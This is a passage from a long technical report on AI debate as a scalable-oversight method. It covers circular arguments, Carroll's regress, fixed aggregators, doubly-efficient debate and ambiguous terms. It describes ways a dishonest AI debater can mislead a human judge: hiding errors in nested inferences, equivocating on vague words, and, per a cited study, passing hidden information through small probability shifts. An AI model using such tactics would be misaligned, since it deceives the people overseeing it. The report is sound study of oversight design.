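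This can happen to someone who has good reasons for an answer. Barnes and colleagues tried a question about the odd behaviour of slinkies, the coiled spring toys. Videos clearly showed what happens, but the debaters and experimenters couldn't easily find a convincing explanation of why. The team decided to avoid such questions, and did not expect debate to work when a debater has evidence for an answer but no explanation. Barnes gave Filan a similar example about AI models. A model may rely on a rule of thumb that worked throughout its training, but a judge could not check that without going through all the training data.

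Even when an explanation exists, the debater may not have used it to find the answer. Barnes and Christiano point out that an honest debater may have used intuitions and shortcuts, and then has to either justify these to the judge or lay out the whole argument without them.

Li and colleagues accept a related limitation in their protocol, which uses a rule agreed in advance to compute the answer to a claim from the answers to its subclaims. The rule may reject a correct decomposition that is hard to verify, but they consider it useful as long as it accepts most of the obviously valid ones.

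The question that Barnes and Christiano added has two possible meanings, depending on how the judge understands "given". If the support for the true answer was irrelevant, a judge who treats the round's answers as settled and then considers anything else the players can argue will still prefer the true answer, but a judge who considers only those answers will have no reason to prefer either side.

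### Subclaims that restate the claim

Neither reading rules out a *circular decomposition*, in which a subclaim restates the claim. Suppose the defender says that the water level rises because the surface of the water ends up higher. Anyone who accepts the subclaim has to accept the claim, so *E* is true on both readings. The proof still holds, because the claim is false, which makes the subclaim false, and the challenger can correctly object to it. But the next round is about the same question in different words. The proof guarantees that the challenger can always move to a false statement, but not that the statement will be easier to judge than the previous one.

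A circular argument can also span several rounds. The defender could say that the level rises because the melting cube takes up more space below the surface, and two rounds later support that claim by saying that the level rises. No single round contains a restatement, so checking each round separately would not reveal the circularity.

The payments that Barnes and Christiano introduced against repeated questions do not solve this, because when the defender keeps restating the claim, the honest challenger has to pay for each attempt to reach the error.

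Banning every restatement would go too far. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) describes a method for estimating how likely an AI agent is to have completed its task correctly. A language model splits a broad claim into subclaims that are each necessary and together sufficient, which is stricter than *E* because the claim must also be false if any subclaim is. The model may also replace a claim with a single equivalent one. For example, it can replace "the reported bug has been resolved" with "the modified loop processes every intended index exactly once". The two statements are equivalent for that bug, but a reviewer can see from the second what to look at. A test of whether the subclaims are equivalent to the claim can't distinguish this replacement from an empty restatement, because the difference is in how hard the new statement is to check.

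Systems for formal proof use separate rules for this. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) works from proof sketches in Lean, in which a theorem follows from lemmas, smaller results that the system has not yet proved. The reviewer of a sketch is instructed to reject any lemma that restates the whole theorem without simplifying it, and any "wrapper" lemma. For instance, a sketch might derive a theorem *R* from two lemmas, *P* and "if *P*, then *R*". The derivation is valid, but all the difficulty may now be in the second lemma.

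That wrapper lemma is the same kind of statement as *E*. Seed-Prover can forbid it because Lean checks the step from the lemmas to the theorem. A debate in ordinary language has no such checker, so the challenger must be able to dispute *E*.

*Goedel-Architect* (2026), another system that plans proofs in Lean, also treats cycles among the lemmas as a separate fault, which its software reports as a problem with the graph. When the system fails to prove a lemma, it records either that the lemma is false as stated or that it seems provable but could not be reached from the available results. These diagnoses roughly match the premise objection and the inference objection, though the second diagnosis may only mean that some steps are missing.

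In the prime-counting debate, the argument can't become circular because each round covers a smaller range of numbers. Debates in ordinary language have no such measure of progress, so the challenger has to be able to point out that the argument has returned to the same question. The challenger can do this by objecting to the "overall structure", but not by using the question Barnes and Christiano added, because if the judge has to assume that the surface ends up higher, "the level rises" is the better answer.

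## Judging a disputed inference at once or debating it further

When a challenger disputes an inference, the question is whether the claim follows if its subclaims are true. The designers of a protocol can make this question a leaf, which the judge decides at once, or treat it as another claim, which the defender supports with new subclaims and the challenger attacks as before. The early 2020 rules of Barnes and colleagues combine the two approaches. The players debate a contested objection while rounds remain, and then the judge decides.

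### Supposing that the subclaims are true

An immediate ruling takes little work because the judge doesn't need to know whether the subclaims are true. In the double count of primes, the judge would have to test every number from 1 to 20 to check the subclaims, but only has to notice that both ranges contain 11 to check the inference. Noticing the overlap would be no harder if the ranges ran into the millions.

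Barnes and Christiano use the same kind of supposition for the subclaims. They consider a dishonest debater who argues that if A and B are both true, the honest answer is wrong. The honest debater is confident that A and B can't both be true, but doesn't know which is false. Giving each a probability of 50% would hide this, because the judge might think both could easily be true. Barnes and Christiano therefore have both debaters answer each question assuming that the earlier answers in the same argument are right. The honest debater can then say that A is 50% likely, and that B is 0% likely if A is true.

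The entailment question fits at the end of this sequence, after all the subclaims. With two subclaims, the probability that the whole decomposition holds is

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(*E* given A and B).

The order matters because, in elementary logic, anything follows from contradictory subclaims. A judge who reached *E* without noticing the contradiction would have to approve the inference, so the challenger has to catch the contradiction at B.

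An inference is hard to rule on immediately when judging it takes expert knowledge. Barnes and Christiano sketch a proof that RSA-2048, a very large number from a factoring contest, is not prime. Two of the subclaims are that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies that a particular test always identifies such numbers correctly. A judge can suppose the lemma is true and still have no idea whether the conclusion about the test follows.

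The false argument about the ice cube contains no technical terms, but the step from its three subclaims to a rising water level looks sound to anyone who doesn't think of the ice below the surface. The challenger can mention that ice, but a judge who has to rule at once must then decide whether it shrinks as it melts, and by how much, without hearing further debate.

If the players debate the entailment question instead, the defender has to explain why the three subclaims are enough. The obvious reason is that nothing else about the melting cube affects the water level. The challenger disputes this, and the debate turns to whether ice takes up more room than the water it melts into. A judge who has seen a full bottle burst in the freezer can answer that.

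Throughout this debate, the players must keep assuming that the original subclaims are true. Otherwise, a defender could win with a subclaim that is both false and irrelevant. If the challenger objected to the inference, the defender could save it by proving their own subclaim false, because a material "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. That would win the defender the whole debate, since the winner of the last round wins everything.

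### The box that produces endless electricity

The comments on *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a research summary by Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), contain an example in which the inference is stated separately. In it, bhauth imagines an inventor who says that a box produces electricity endlessly, and an opponent who has to persuade their boss that it doesn't. The opponent says that perpetual motion machines are impossible, but the boss has never heard of the idea. The inventor plugs in a device, it runs, and the boss believes the inventor.

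Rohin Shah suggests that the opponent could, among other replies, dispute the inference by arguing that the demonstration shows that the box can make some electricity, but not that it can make an infinite amount. The boss can rule on this at once without knowing any physics, since everyone has seen a battery run down.

Another reply is an argument that the box can't do what the inventor says. Shah lists four claims:

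1. Energy can be neither created nor destroyed, only transformed.
2. Electricity is a form of energy.
3. The box has no infinite source of energy.
4. "The above three together imply" the conclusion, which is that the box can't go on producing electricity forever.

The inventor can deny any of the four. If the inventor denies several, the protocol samples one and the debate continues only on that one, so the boss doesn't have to understand the others.

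Suppose the inventor denies the fourth. The boss doesn't need to know whether energy is conserved, or even what energy is. The argument has the same form as one about money, in which a person with limited savings can't keep spending forever. The boss would probably accept it.

Strictly, though, the argument has a gap, because energy that leaves the box could come back, just as money that someone pays out can. If heat from the device flowed back into the box and the box turned it all into electricity again, the first three claims would be true and the electricity would never stop. The second law of thermodynamics rules this out, but Shah's sketch doesn't include that law. On the grounds reading, an inventor who pointed out this gap would be making a correct inference objection, even though the box can't work. The comparison with money could help the boss follow the objection, but the boss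 might never have thought of it alone. The opponent could then repair the argument by adding the second law as a subclaim, or say that returning energy counts as an infinite source, which would move the dispute to the third claim.

Shah guesses that bhauth will find the first claim the hardest, and sketches how to support it. People have tested the conservation of energy many times, the confirming evidence outweighs the rest, scientists overwhelmingly accept it, and there are theoretical reasons to expect it. A separate line again states the inference, which is that given all this, it is reasonable to be very confident in the law. Even if the boss supposes the other lines are true, they still have to know how many tests, and of what kinds, justify confidence in a law about every possible machine. bhauth had argued that nobody can reach such a general conclusion from a practical number of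 experiments without abstractions such as entropy, which the boss doesn't understand. This inference is a better candidate for further debate, in which the players could argue about whether the tests covered devices like the box.

bhauth also asks what happens if the judge says "What is energy?" and nobody can explain it. Shah does not expect so large a gap in understanding if the debaters have unlimited time to explain, and wants developers to keep the gap between debaters and judge small. A judge can sometimes rule on an inference without understanding its terms, as the comparison with money shows. But if the inference fails because of some fact about energy that isn't true of money, that judge will miss it.

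### Carroll's regress

If the inference from three premises needs a fourth line, the inference from all four might seem to need a fifth. Lewis Carroll made a story out of this problem in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). Achilles and the Tortoise discuss a short argument from Euclid:

- A: If two things each equal a third thing, they equal one another.
- B: Two sides of a certain triangle each equal a third thing.
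- Z: Those two sides equal one another.

The Tortoise describes two readers who don't yet have to accept Z. One agrees that Z follows from A and B but doesn't accept A and B, which amounts to a premise objection. The other accepts A and B but doesn't accept that Z follows, which is an inference objection. The Tortoise plays the second reader and challenges Achilles to force it logically to accept Z.

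Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept the missing "if" statement. It agrees, provided he writes the statement in his notebook, and then points out that it could accept everything in the notebook and still not accept Z.

| What the Tortoise has accepted | What it wants written down next |
|---|---|
| A and B | C: if A and B are true, Z must be true |
| A, B and C | D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true |
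| A, B, C and D | if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true |

Achilles protests that logic would force the Tortoise to accept Z. The Tortoise replies that whatever logic tells it is worth writing down. Months later, the narrator finds them still adding steps to the notebook. They have written a thousand and one, and the Tortoise says there are several million to come.

Carroll's C is the statement this report has called *E*. If a challenger denies *E*, the defender can argue for it. But a challenger who behaves like the Tortoise grants every subclaim and *E*, and still denies that *x* follows. The defender can add "if the subclaims and *E* are true, then *x*", but the challenger will grant that too. If the argument started with two subclaims, the tenth such statement, counting *E* as the first, has eleven conditions, and nobody has learned anything more about *x*.

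This could happen under either remedy the OpenAI team tried. If the rules let a player object to the "overall structure" of an argument, the player can object again after the defender writes down the inference. Under the later rules, an argument about which answer is better given the subclaims comes with another question of the same kind, so a stubborn player could keep choosing that question. The limit on rounds or the payments would eventually end the debate, but the players would have wasted it.

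### Applying a rule instead of adding a premise

The standard reply is that Achilles should never have written C down as a premise. A rule of inference lets a person move from some statements to another, and the person applies the rule without adding it to the statements. Bertrand Russell gave an early version of this reply in *The Principles of Mathematics* (1903). He distinguished "implies", which can relate propositions that nobody asserts, from "therefore", which relates only asserted ones. If the condition of a true "if" statement is also true, one may drop the condition and assert the rest. Russell added that this principle "eludes formal statement", since writing it down as another implication restarts the regress.

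Engel (2005), in *Dummett, Achilles and the tortoise*, says the most common moral drawn from Lewis Carroll's story is that a premise differs from a rule. Carroll told the editor of *Mind* that the truth of the condition, the truth of the conclusion and the validity of the sequence are "three distinct propositions". Gilbert Ryle replied that knowing a rule means knowing how to do something, and that no list of statements can replace that ability. According to Rapaport, in the email *Re: Lewis Carroll* (2010), a paper by Wisdom argues that further arguments can't justify a rule, and that it must be justified by the fact that it never leads from truths to a falsehood.

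The reply hasn't satisfied everyone, and Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in their introduction to a collection also titled *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, report that no resolution has won acceptance in over 120 years. Engel argues that a person could admit that A and B imply Z, and even that believing Z is reasonable, without being moved to believe it. But a debate protocol doesn't have to move the challenger to believe anything. A chess player who agrees that the position is checkmate but refuses to accept defeat has still lost, and the rules of a debate can likewise count the Tortoise as having lost.

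To do this, the designers have to build the rule into the moves the debate allows. To deny *x*, the challenger must dispute one of the *q* + 1 statements (the subclaims and *E*). If the challenger disputes none of them, the program that runs the debate should record *x* as established without asking the judge whether *x* follows. Otherwise a judge who accepted every statement but felt unsure about *x* could restart the regress.

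Gilbert Plumer, whose argument Botting (2021) discusses, denies that an argument contains a claim about its own inference, because he thinks such claims lead to Carroll's regress. A protocol can list *E* as a claim without causing the regress, as long as it doesn't require another claim for the step that uses *E*.

The players can still debate *E* itself. When the defender of the ice cube argument says that nothing else affects the level, the defender is making a new claim about the world, which the challenger can show is false. The Tortoise's statements only repeat what is already in the notebook. But the players can also dispute whether the new support entails *E*, so the rules must specify when the judge decides a question of this kind. The judge could reasonably do so once the defender has no new facts to offer.

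Russell's principle lets a reasoner drop a condition that is true, but not one that is only likely, so it also needs care when debaters use probabilities. Suppose the challenger grants three subclaims and *E* with 95% confidence each. The four 5% chances of error can add up, so the probability of *x* could be as low as 80%. A program that recorded *x* as established would hide this uncertainty.

### Small steps or hidden errors

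If the judge has to rule on each disputed inference immediately, the defender must keep the steps small enough for the judge to follow. Suppose an argument has 64 small steps, each resting on the one before, and the mistake is in the first. If the debate starts from the conclusion and covers one step per round, the challenger needs 64 rounds to reach the mistake.

The defender can shorten the debate with subclaims about inferences, such as that the evidence establishes some halfway point and that the halfway point establishes the claim. The judge can easily see that these two subclaims together are enough. Each covers 32 steps, so six rounds of halving leave one step. But the players are then debating a long inference that they call a premise, and they would have debated a long inference under the other design anyway.

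An honest argument broken into small steps can be very large. Barnes and Christiano drew two partial argument trees from their physics debates, and each already had about 30 questions with less than half of the tree expanded. In a third tree, about icebergs, only one branch had reached a leaf after more than 20 questions. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one of those questions, and would have had to go back and restructure that part of the argument to cover all the forces on the iceberg. Debaters need an answer ready for whichever path the debate takes.

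Further debate lets the defender take larger steps and explain only those that the challenger disputes. It also gives a dishonest defender more room to hide an error. In Barnes and Christiano's example of a false claim F supported by "A" and "A implies F", the defender picks an A that has a 50% chance of being true. If the challenger disputes the inference, the defender picks another such statement, C, and offers two subclaims:

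- C implies that A implies F.
- If C implies that A implies F, then A implies F.

If "A implies F" is false, exactly one of these two statements is false. It is the one at the top if C is true, and the other if C is false. The defender can defend A in the same way, using a third statement. Exactly one of the resulting four statements is false, and each is equally likely to be it. The error is therefore inside the inference half the time, and each further round of debate about the inference adds another nested "if".

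On the grounds reading, a judge who ruled immediately on "A implies F" could reject it if A plainly had nothing to do with F. Barnes and Christiano's recipe for ordinary language avoids immediate rejection by using subclaims that are relevant and sound like something an honest debater would say. A judge might then need to know the subject well to reject the inference at once, while a judge who waited would face a more convoluted question. For some arguments, designers can avoid both problems by deciding beforehand which steps are allowed.

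### What the challenger stakes

Under the rules of Barnes and colleagues, a challenger risks little by raising an objection until the defender contests it. They describe a player who contests an objection as willing to "die on the hill" of whether it was correct. The challenger must accept the same risk, because a challenger whose inference objection fails loses the whole debate, even if one of the subclaims was false.

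This gives a challenger with a good objection a strong reason not to raise a bad one instead. Suppose the judge would uphold a premise objection 80% of the time and a doubtful inference objection 10% of the time. Choosing the inference objection would lower the challenger's chance of winning by 70 percentage points. But a challenger who faces a true claim with sound support has no good objection to raise. If saying nothing means losing, and the judge wrongly upholds 5% of objections to sound inferences, a frivolous objection raises the challenger's chance of winning from zero to 5%, so the threat of losing doesn't deter the challenger from making one.

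Staying silent can also hurt a debater. When no contested objections remained before the last round, Barnes and colleagues told the judge to assume that there were no other obvious objections the judge would probably have accepted. A challenger who noticed a bad inference but didn't object would therefore lose the benefit of having noticed it. They also told the judge to assume that each conceded objection would probably have succeeded. A defender therefore can't safely concede a frivolous objection to save time, but contesting it may use up one of the limited rounds.

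Barnes and Christiano later added a rule that deducts points from a debater for each choice of the next branch. Suppose a win is worth one point and each choice loses the debater 0.06 points. A challenger with a 5% chance of success then does better to stay silent. However, an honest challenger who has to follow an error through ten rounds loses 0.6 points. That challenger comes out ahead only if the deduction is below 0.1 points per choice, and with a deduction that small, a frivolous objection that needs only one round is still worth making if it has a 10% chance of success.

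When debaters are scored on their probabilities, the amount a challenger can lose depends on how strongly it objects. Suppose the defender says an inference is 99% likely to hold, and the judge finds that it does. Under a logarithmic score like the one Barnes and Christiano use, a challenger who gave it 90% scores about 0.1 units less than the defender, while one who gave it 1% scores about 4.6 units less. The challenger therefore risks little by expressing mild doubt but loses heavily by flatly denying a sound inference, provided that the judge recognises it as sound.

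## Inference rules fixed before the debate

In several formal protocols, all parties agree before the debate on an *aggregator*, a rule that computes the answer to a claim from the answers to its subclaims. A computer program applies the rule in every round, so the debaters have no inference to dispute and the judge never has to decide whether a claim follows from its subclaims.

### What an aggregator has to guarantee

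Li and colleagues treat each claim as a question whose correct answer is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Their aggregator is a simple algorithm, here called *M*, with three inputs:

- the claim *x*
- the list *y* of its *q* subclaims
- the list *z* of answers to them, each 1 or 0

*M* accepts or rejects a decomposition based only on *x* and *y*, regardless of the answers to the subclaims. If it rejects the decomposition, it outputs a failure symbol. If it accepts, it outputs 1 or 0 as the answer to *x*. The definition requires this output to be correct when all the answers to the subclaims are correct. If some of those answers are wrong, the output may be wrong.

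The simplest aggregator is AND, which outputs 1 only if every answer is 1. Li and colleagues also use majority vote. In their social science example, the claim is that a statistical modelling assumption is justified, and each subclaim is that a particular published paper is correct and supports the assumption. The claim counts as true if most of the subclaims are true.

With AND, the guarantee requires more than *E*, the statement that the claim is true if all the subclaims are. The claim must also be false if any subclaim is false, because the defender may be arguing for a "no". For example, the claim that there are 8 primes up to 20 is true, but a dishonest defender could answer 0 and offer the subclaims "there are 5 primes up to 10" and "there are 3 primes from 11 to 20". Both are false, so the defender truthfully answers 0 to each, and AND outputs 0. The challenger can't find a wrong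 answer to attack, even though the claim is true. *E* is true here, since 5 and 3 make 8, so an aggregator that applied AND to any two counts with the right sum would violate the definition.

It is safer to ask how many primes each range contains and let *M* add the counts. Li and colleagues define the aggregator only for answers of 1 and 0, but the same definition works for counts. *M* accepts two ranges if together they cover the original range exactly once, and then outputs the sum of their counts.

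### Losing without a ruling

Li and colleagues make the defender lose immediately if it proposes a decomposition that *M* rejects, or if it gives answers from which *M* computes a result that differs from the defender's own answer to the claim. For example, a defender that says there are 9 primes up to 20 loses if *M* computes 8 from its answers.

| Ranges and counts the defender offers | What *M* does | Result |
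|---|---|---|
| 5 up to 11; 4 from 11 to 20 | rejects the ranges, which both contain 11 | the defender loses |
| 4 up to 10; 4 from 11 to 20 | accepts the ranges and computes 8 | the defender loses |
| 5 up to 10; 4 from 11 to 20 | accepts the ranges and computes 9 | the debate continues |

The defender can stay in the debate only by giving a false count, and the challenger can dispute that count with a premise objection.

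These losses replace the inference objection. The challenger no longer has to convince a judge of the double count, because the program finds the overlap by comparing the ends of the ranges. The challenger also can't raise a frivolous inference objection or ask for another premise, as Carroll's Tortoise does. Li and colleagues do let the challenger object that errors in a few subclaims could too easily overturn the claim, but a decomposition can have that weakness and still be valid.

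The false argument about the ice cube would also fail. Its three subclaims are true and its claim is false, so an aggregator that accepted the decomposition would have to output 0 when given three answers of 1. AND outputs 1 for those answers, so an aggregator based on AND has to reject the argument.

### Where the proof uses the guarantee

Li and colleagues prove that a defender who gives a wrong answer can't be sure of winning. The proof first has to show that a wrong answer to a claim always comes with a wrong answer to at least one subclaim. Let *a* be the defender's answer to *x* and *g* the correct answer, and suppose that they differ. Let *z* be the defender's answers to the subclaims and *z*\* the correct ones. If all the defender's answers to the subclaims were correct, *z* would equal *z*\*, and therefore

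*a* = *M*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = *M*(*x*, *y*, *z*\*) = *g*.

The first equality holds because the defender would otherwise have lost for inconsistency. The second holds because *z* and *z*\* are the same. The third is the aggregator's guarantee, which applies only because *M* accepted the decomposition. But *a* and *g* differ, so at least one of the defender's answers to the subclaims is wrong.

Li and colleagues call the set of wrong answers *B*, and this line of their proof shows that *B* is not empty. If *M* accepted an invalid decomposition, the third equality could fail and *B* could be empty. The rest of the proof, which bounds the chance of picking a member of *B*, would then be useless.

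The earlier proof allowed for *E* to be the false one of the *q* + 1 statements. Here the designers have vouched for the inference in advance, so the error must be among the *q* answers.

### Eight steps in halves

The guarantee is easiest to check for a computation written out step by step. Suppose the defender says that doubling 1 eight times gives 248, and writes down the values 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 62, 124, 248. The correct result is 256. The sixth step is wrong, because twice 32 is 64. The seventh and eighth steps are valid, since each doubles the number before it.

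| Claim | Subclaims | Challenger picks |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 steps are correct | steps 1 to 4 (true); steps 5 to 8 (false) | steps 5 to 8 |
| Steps 5 to 8 are correct | steps 5 and 6 (false); steps 7 and 8 (true) | steps 5 and 6 |
| Steps 5 and 6 are correct | step 5 (true); step 6 (false) | step 6 |
| Step 6 is correct | none | the judge decides |

A claim about a run of steps is true exactly when the claims about both halves are true, so AND satisfies the guarantee in both directions. People can see this without knowing what the steps do. The program must also check that the record starts at 1 and ends at 248. Otherwise the defender could support the answer with a correct record of a different calculation.

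In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that every computation can be decomposed this way. A claim about 2^k steps is the AND of two claims about half as many steps each, and the splitting repeats down to single steps. Their aggregator is an earlier version of the one Li and colleagues use, but it cannot reject.

### Disputes between computers

Cryptographers used the same kind of search before anyone proposed AI debate. In *Refereed delegation of computation*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) consider a client with a weak computer who gives the same program to several servers and doesn't trust any of them. Their protocol finds the correct result as long as at least one server is honest, and the number of rounds grows logarithmically with the length of the computation. They built a prototype for Windows programs and tested it on commercial cloud servers.

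If two servers start from the same state and end in different ones, they must first diverge at some step. The client finds that step by binary search and reruns it. The program determines what each step must produce, so neither server's result can be justified in some other way.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to disputes about neural network training. The referee compares short digital fingerprints of the saved states to find the first training step where two providers differ, then the first differing operation within that step. It re-runs only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

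This works only if honest providers always get identical results. Chips round after each addition, so adding three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Two honest providers with different hardware could therefore end up in a dispute. To prevent this, Arun and colleagues wrote software that makes every chip add in the same order. The software added about 60% overhead to running or training a small Llama language model.

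A general rule also takes more rounds than one designed for the subject. *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* (2025) compares dispute rules for a blockchain system in which a player must show that a transaction request belongs to a batch of 4,096. Searching through the checking program step by step takes 21 moves per player, while rules that follow the tree in which the system stores the batch take 4.

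### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) brought this approach to AI debate. The debate is "doubly efficient" because an honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, while the judge needs far less. In one version, the defender gives only the state of the computation at the halfway point, rather than every step. The challenger says which half is wrong, the defender gives the state at the middle of that half, and they repeat this until one step is left.

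In the doubling example, the defender might say that the value after four steps is 16. The challenger then picks the second half, because four more doublings give 256, not 248. If the defender instead says that the halfway value is 15.5, four more doublings do give 248, but four doublings of 1 give 16, not 15.5, so the error is now in the first half.

The AND rule works in only one direction, since a claim can be true even when both its halves are false. This happens if the defender correctly says that the result is 256 but gives 15 as the halfway value. It does no harm, because the defender in this protocol always argues for "yes", so a defender who gives a bad halfway value can lose a debate about a true claim but can't win one about a false claim.

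In another version, the defender writes out the whole computation and the challenger points to one faulty step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) applies this to circuits built from logic gates. The defender states the output of every gate, and the challenger points to one whose output does not follow from its two inputs. This is an inference objection, but everyone knows the circuit, so the judge can look up what that kind of gate does instead of weighing arguments. If an AND gate has inputs 1 and 0 and the defender gave its output as 1, the defender loses. For a circuit with about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits: 20 to find the gate, two for its inputs and one for its output.

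The circuit protocol needs the whole computation beforehand, but Li and colleagues' protocol needs only the aggregator, and the defender invents the decompositions during the debate. This is closer to how people argue, but the aggregator has to recognise valid decompositions of claims that nobody anticipated.

### The cost of a fixed rule

If an aggregator rejects too many decompositions, some true answers lose. An honest defender might show that there are 8 primes up to 20 by counting the 12 numbers that are not prime and subtracting 12 from 20. This is valid, but an aggregator that only adds up the counts of primes in different ranges would reject it, and the defender would lose. To be sure of winning, an honest defender needs a complete tree of accepted decompositions and must be able to answer the questions in it. Li and colleagues accept this drawback for decompositions that are hard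 to verify.

Accepting too much is worse, because a dishonest defender needs only one invalid form that *M* accepts and can use it in every debate where it fits. An aggregator that judged 99% of decompositions correctly could still fail regularly, because the defender chooses which decomposition to offer.

Li and colleagues therefore require that people can easily verify the guarantee. For halves of a computation, people only have to do this once, because the same short argument covers every later debate. Majority vote is harder to verify. Suppose 40 of the 99 published papers on a modelling assumption are correct and support it. The defender lists only 60 papers, including those 40, and answers truthfully about each. Majority vote outputs 1, although most of the 99 papers don't support the assumption. This fault is like the double count of primes, except that the defender leaves papers out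 instead of counting something twice.

*M* would have to reject the incomplete list, but a simple algorithm can't tell from the list alone what is missing. The designers could choose a database and search terms before the debate. They could also require the subclaim "these are all the published papers on the question", and have *M* output 1 only if that subclaim is true and most of the papers support the assumption. A challenger who knew of a missing paper could then make a premise objection. Counting the new subclaim as just another vote would not be enough, because it would be only one of 61.

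Even with a complete list, majority vote is valid only if the majority of papers is right. Li and colleagues introduce the rule by supposing that "we would believe this claim" if most correct, published papers supported it. If researchers tend not to publish results that count against the assumption, the assumption could be unjustified even when every answer about a published paper is correct. A challenger who knew this could not use it during the debate, because all the parties agreed to the rule at the start.

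### Plans and contracts in ordinary language

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras intend their protocol for ordinary language too. The "program" can be a set of written instructions, some of which call for human judgement. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students and writes a plan for combining the existing studies. The plan includes only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and excludes any with clear methodological flaws. One AI model carries out the plan and records its reasons, while the other looks for a step the first did incorrectly.

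Suppose the first model leaves out a study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If the second model disputes this, human raters look at the study, and the first model wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. The raters don't have to read the other studies.

The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the plan. It depends on *K*, which measures how strongly the result can change when the probabilities of the human answers change. With *K* = 1, the protocol's formula gives about 20 million judgements for a single disputed step. That number comes from a mathematical proof and is not a practical recommendation, but it means the formal protocol is far from something a project could run as written.

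The plan fixes the inference from the studies to the conclusion before the debate starts, and the raters also can't consider whether the plan answers the researcher's question. Exam results might be a poor measure of learning, or six weeks might be too short, but the second model can only argue that the first has not followed the instructions.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a version in which the model writes the plan itself and justifies each step. The fixed instructions are then to check that every step and its justification are "clearly correct" before carrying out the plan. This lets the other model dispute the plan, but it also brings the entailment question back as a leaf of the debate, where a person has to decide whether the justification is good enough.

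Human judgement is hard to include in such proofs because classical methods for checking an untrusted computer assume a precisely defined computation, as Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate*. Human judgement is a black box, which gives answers without revealing how it reached them. *Refereed Learning* (2025), which uses two competing systems to check the properties of black-box models, also reports that the known protocols for refereed delegation do not seem to apply directly. Chen and colleagues need only a single untrusted system in some cases, for example when the result stays the same even if a small share of the human answers change, but they still need the rest of the computation written as a circuit.

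Ordinary arguments have no such circuit. To accept or reject the ice cube argument, *M* would have to work out whether anything not covered by the three subclaims affects the water level, which is the entailment question again. A language model could attempt this, but the proof would then hold only for decompositions that the model judged correctly, and training would reward the defender for finding ones it misjudged.

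Some arguments are harder to split than a computation, though they look as easy. The judge can check a step in a computation by itself because its correctness depends only on the values it uses. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras mention legal contracts that are too long for an expert to read for every training example. A defender might split "this 200-page contract is sound" into 200 subclaims, one for each page. But a clause on page 150 may contradict one on page 3 even if each page is sound by itself, so AND would be an invalid rule here. Adding a subclaim for every pair of pages would catch such contradictions, but there are 19,900 pairs, and some problems involve three clauses.

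A valid rule also lets the defender choose among the arguments it allows. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study this freedom in doubly-efficient debate, where a debater can change its probabilities slightly without losing. They show that a debater can use these changes to convey information unrelated to the question, and that the total information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The verdict can still be correct, so an aggregator would not detect the problem.

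For arguments in ordinary language, designers could use an aggregator only for forms of decomposition people have checked, such as splitting a numerical range or a fixed list, and allow an inference objection against any other decomposition. An honest defender with an unusual argument would then have to defend the inference instead of losing at once. A dishonest defender could still try an invalid decomposition, but would have to get it past the challenger and the judge.

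## Ambiguous terms that make each objection miss

The proof that a correct objection always exists assumes that every subclaim has one fixed meaning. Li and colleagues build this assumption into their model by giving each subclaim a single correct answer. But debaters who write in ordinary language can leave a term vague and settle its meaning once they know which objection they have to answer.

### One subclaim with two readings

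Suppose a defender supports a false claim Y by arguing that X is true and that X implies Y, but X is ambiguous. Its *weak reading* is true but doesn't imply Y, while its *strong reading* implies Y but is false. If the challenger disputes X, the defender claims to have meant the weak reading. If the challenger disputes the inference, the defender claims to have meant the strong one.

| What the defender claims to have meant | Premise objection | Inference objection |
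|---|---|---|
| Weak reading | fails | succeeds |
| Strong reading | succeeds | fails |

The challenger has to choose between disputing the inference and disputing a premise before the defender chooses what the ambiguous term means, so the defender can pick the meaning that makes the objection miss. Barnes and colleagues, who ran into this problem in their physics debates, compare it to the *motte-and-bailey* fallacy, in which someone advances a bold position and retreats to a modest one when challenged. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026), a test of how well language models resist fallacies, uses the traditional name *equivocation* for arguments that use an ambiguous word in more than one sense.

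A careful reader can catch an equivocation in an essay by comparing the places where the word occurs. In a recursive debate, the players pursue only one objection, so the defender needs only one reading of the word, and the judge may never see the other in use. Barnes told Filan that the defender can then easily interpret the word in whichever way suits the current round. The judge can't rule against everyone who writes ambiguously, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters will write ambiguously too.

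### The iceberg and the word "between"

In one of the physics debates, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub of water. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over.

Suppose the ice weighs 900 grams. It floats by pushing aside 900 grams of water, which is 900 cubic centimetres. At first, the air bubble takes up 200 of those cubic centimetres. Then the air escapes through a crack, water fills the bubble, and the iceberg settles lower.

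| Volume below the waterline | Before the air escapes | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ice | 700 cm³ | 900 cm³ |
| Air | 200 cm³ | 0 |
| Ice and air together | 900 cm³ | 900 cm³ |

On the weak reading, "the iceberg" means only the ice. Its displacement increases, but the water level stays the same because water has taken the place of the air. If "the iceberg" includes the air, an increase in its displacement would raise the water level, but its displacement doesn't increase.

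Barnes and colleagues mention other ambiguities in the same phrase. "Displacement" could refer to the volume under water or to the effect of the iceberg's weight, and "weight" could mean mass times gravity or the slightly smaller downward force left after subtracting the buoyancy of the surrounding air. The iceberg also displaces air, so a debater could mean the displaced water, the displaced air, or both. Combined with the choice about the bubble, these options give as many as 18 readings.

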